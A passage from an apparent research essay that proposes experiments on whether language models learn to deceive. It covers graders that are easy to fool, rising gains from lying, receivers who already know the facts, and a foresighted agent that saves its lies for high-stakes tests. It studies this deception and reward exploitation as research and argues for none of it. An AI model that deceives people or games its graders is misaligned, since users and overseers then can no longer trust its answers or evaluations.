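People can easily treat the robots as a minimum estimate of the danger by citing only the differences that favor deception, or dismiss them by citing only honesty training and human oversight. Nobody has measured the size of each effect, so there is no good basis yet for saying whether the differences together make deception more or less likely.

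### Studies that would change our expectations more

The most useful study would separate what a model gains in a game from what its training rewarded. Researchers could train several copies of one model on the same tasks, half with graders that reliably catch false statements and half with graders that are easy to fool. They would then have every copy play a game that none had trained on, and increase the gain from misleading the other player in steps, starting from zero.

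If the regularity claim is right, both groups will mislead more as the gain increases. If the exploitation claim is right, the increase will be mainly in the group whose graders were easy to fool. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, the probability would rise from 0.30 to 0.72 if the honestly trained copies misled almost as often as the others, and fall to 0.16 if they stayed honest at every level of gain.

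Testing several levels is better than testing two because deception may begin only above some threshold. In Wolitzky's four-state example, where the threshold is a bias of 1/8, an experiment that compared no bias with a bias of 1/16 would show honesty both times and miss the change. The robot study with five levels of relatedness is a good example.

A second experiment could change only what the receiver knows. A lie can't mislead someone who already has the facts, so a model that lies in order to mislead should lie less to such a person. Shkolnikov found some evidence of this, but the prompt about the informed manager also reminded the model of the right answer. To avoid this problem, both versions of the prompt could say that Anna has read a memo with the facts and Ben hasn't, and differ only in which of them the model is asked to report to. Researchers would also have to confirm that the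 model can give the true answer, perhaps by asking it when it has nothing to gain from lying.

To study how capability affects deception, researchers should compare models of different sizes trained on the same data with the same rewards. Comparing models from different companies mixes the effect of size with the effect of training. The tasks should also be about equally hard for each model to complete honestly. Varying the receiver would help too, because a strong sender may easily deceive a weak receiver but hardly ever deceive an equally strong one.

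Experimenters could give models no honesty training, a little or a lot. This would start to show how honesty training combines with a reward for misleading, which no current theory can predict. The regularity claim would gain support if a model trained for honesty told the truth when a lie would earn it 1 point but lied when a lie would earn it 100. It would lose support if the model stayed honest at high stakes and in games quite unlike its training. The high-stakes tests matter most, because an agent with foresight might save its lies for them.

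Researchers should publish their predictions before they run any of these studies, stating what counts as a misleading answer, which conditions should trigger one, and how large an effect they expect. Naming the trigger in advance would hold supporters of the regularity claim to their forecast. Critics should publish predictions too, since after the fact they can always find something in a model's training that might have rewarded a lie. Researchers should also report the games in which no deception appeared.

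These studies would need about 430 independent conversations in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in misleading answers from 5% to 10%. They would also need several copies of the model trained separately from the start, because even thousands of conversations with one model are evidence only about that model.

Toy experiments are still useful because researchers can easily repeat them hundreds of times, changing one assumption each time. They could add food sources to the robot arena, as Mitri suggested, or give the robots enough memory to recognize a neighbor that had misled them. If the robots stopped using their lights to mislead each other when food was plentiful, that would be a reason to look for deception in AI first where systems compete for something scarce, such as a customer's single purchase. If they stopped when they could recognize one another, it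 would be worth testing whether language models mislead people less when users can see a record of the models' past answers.
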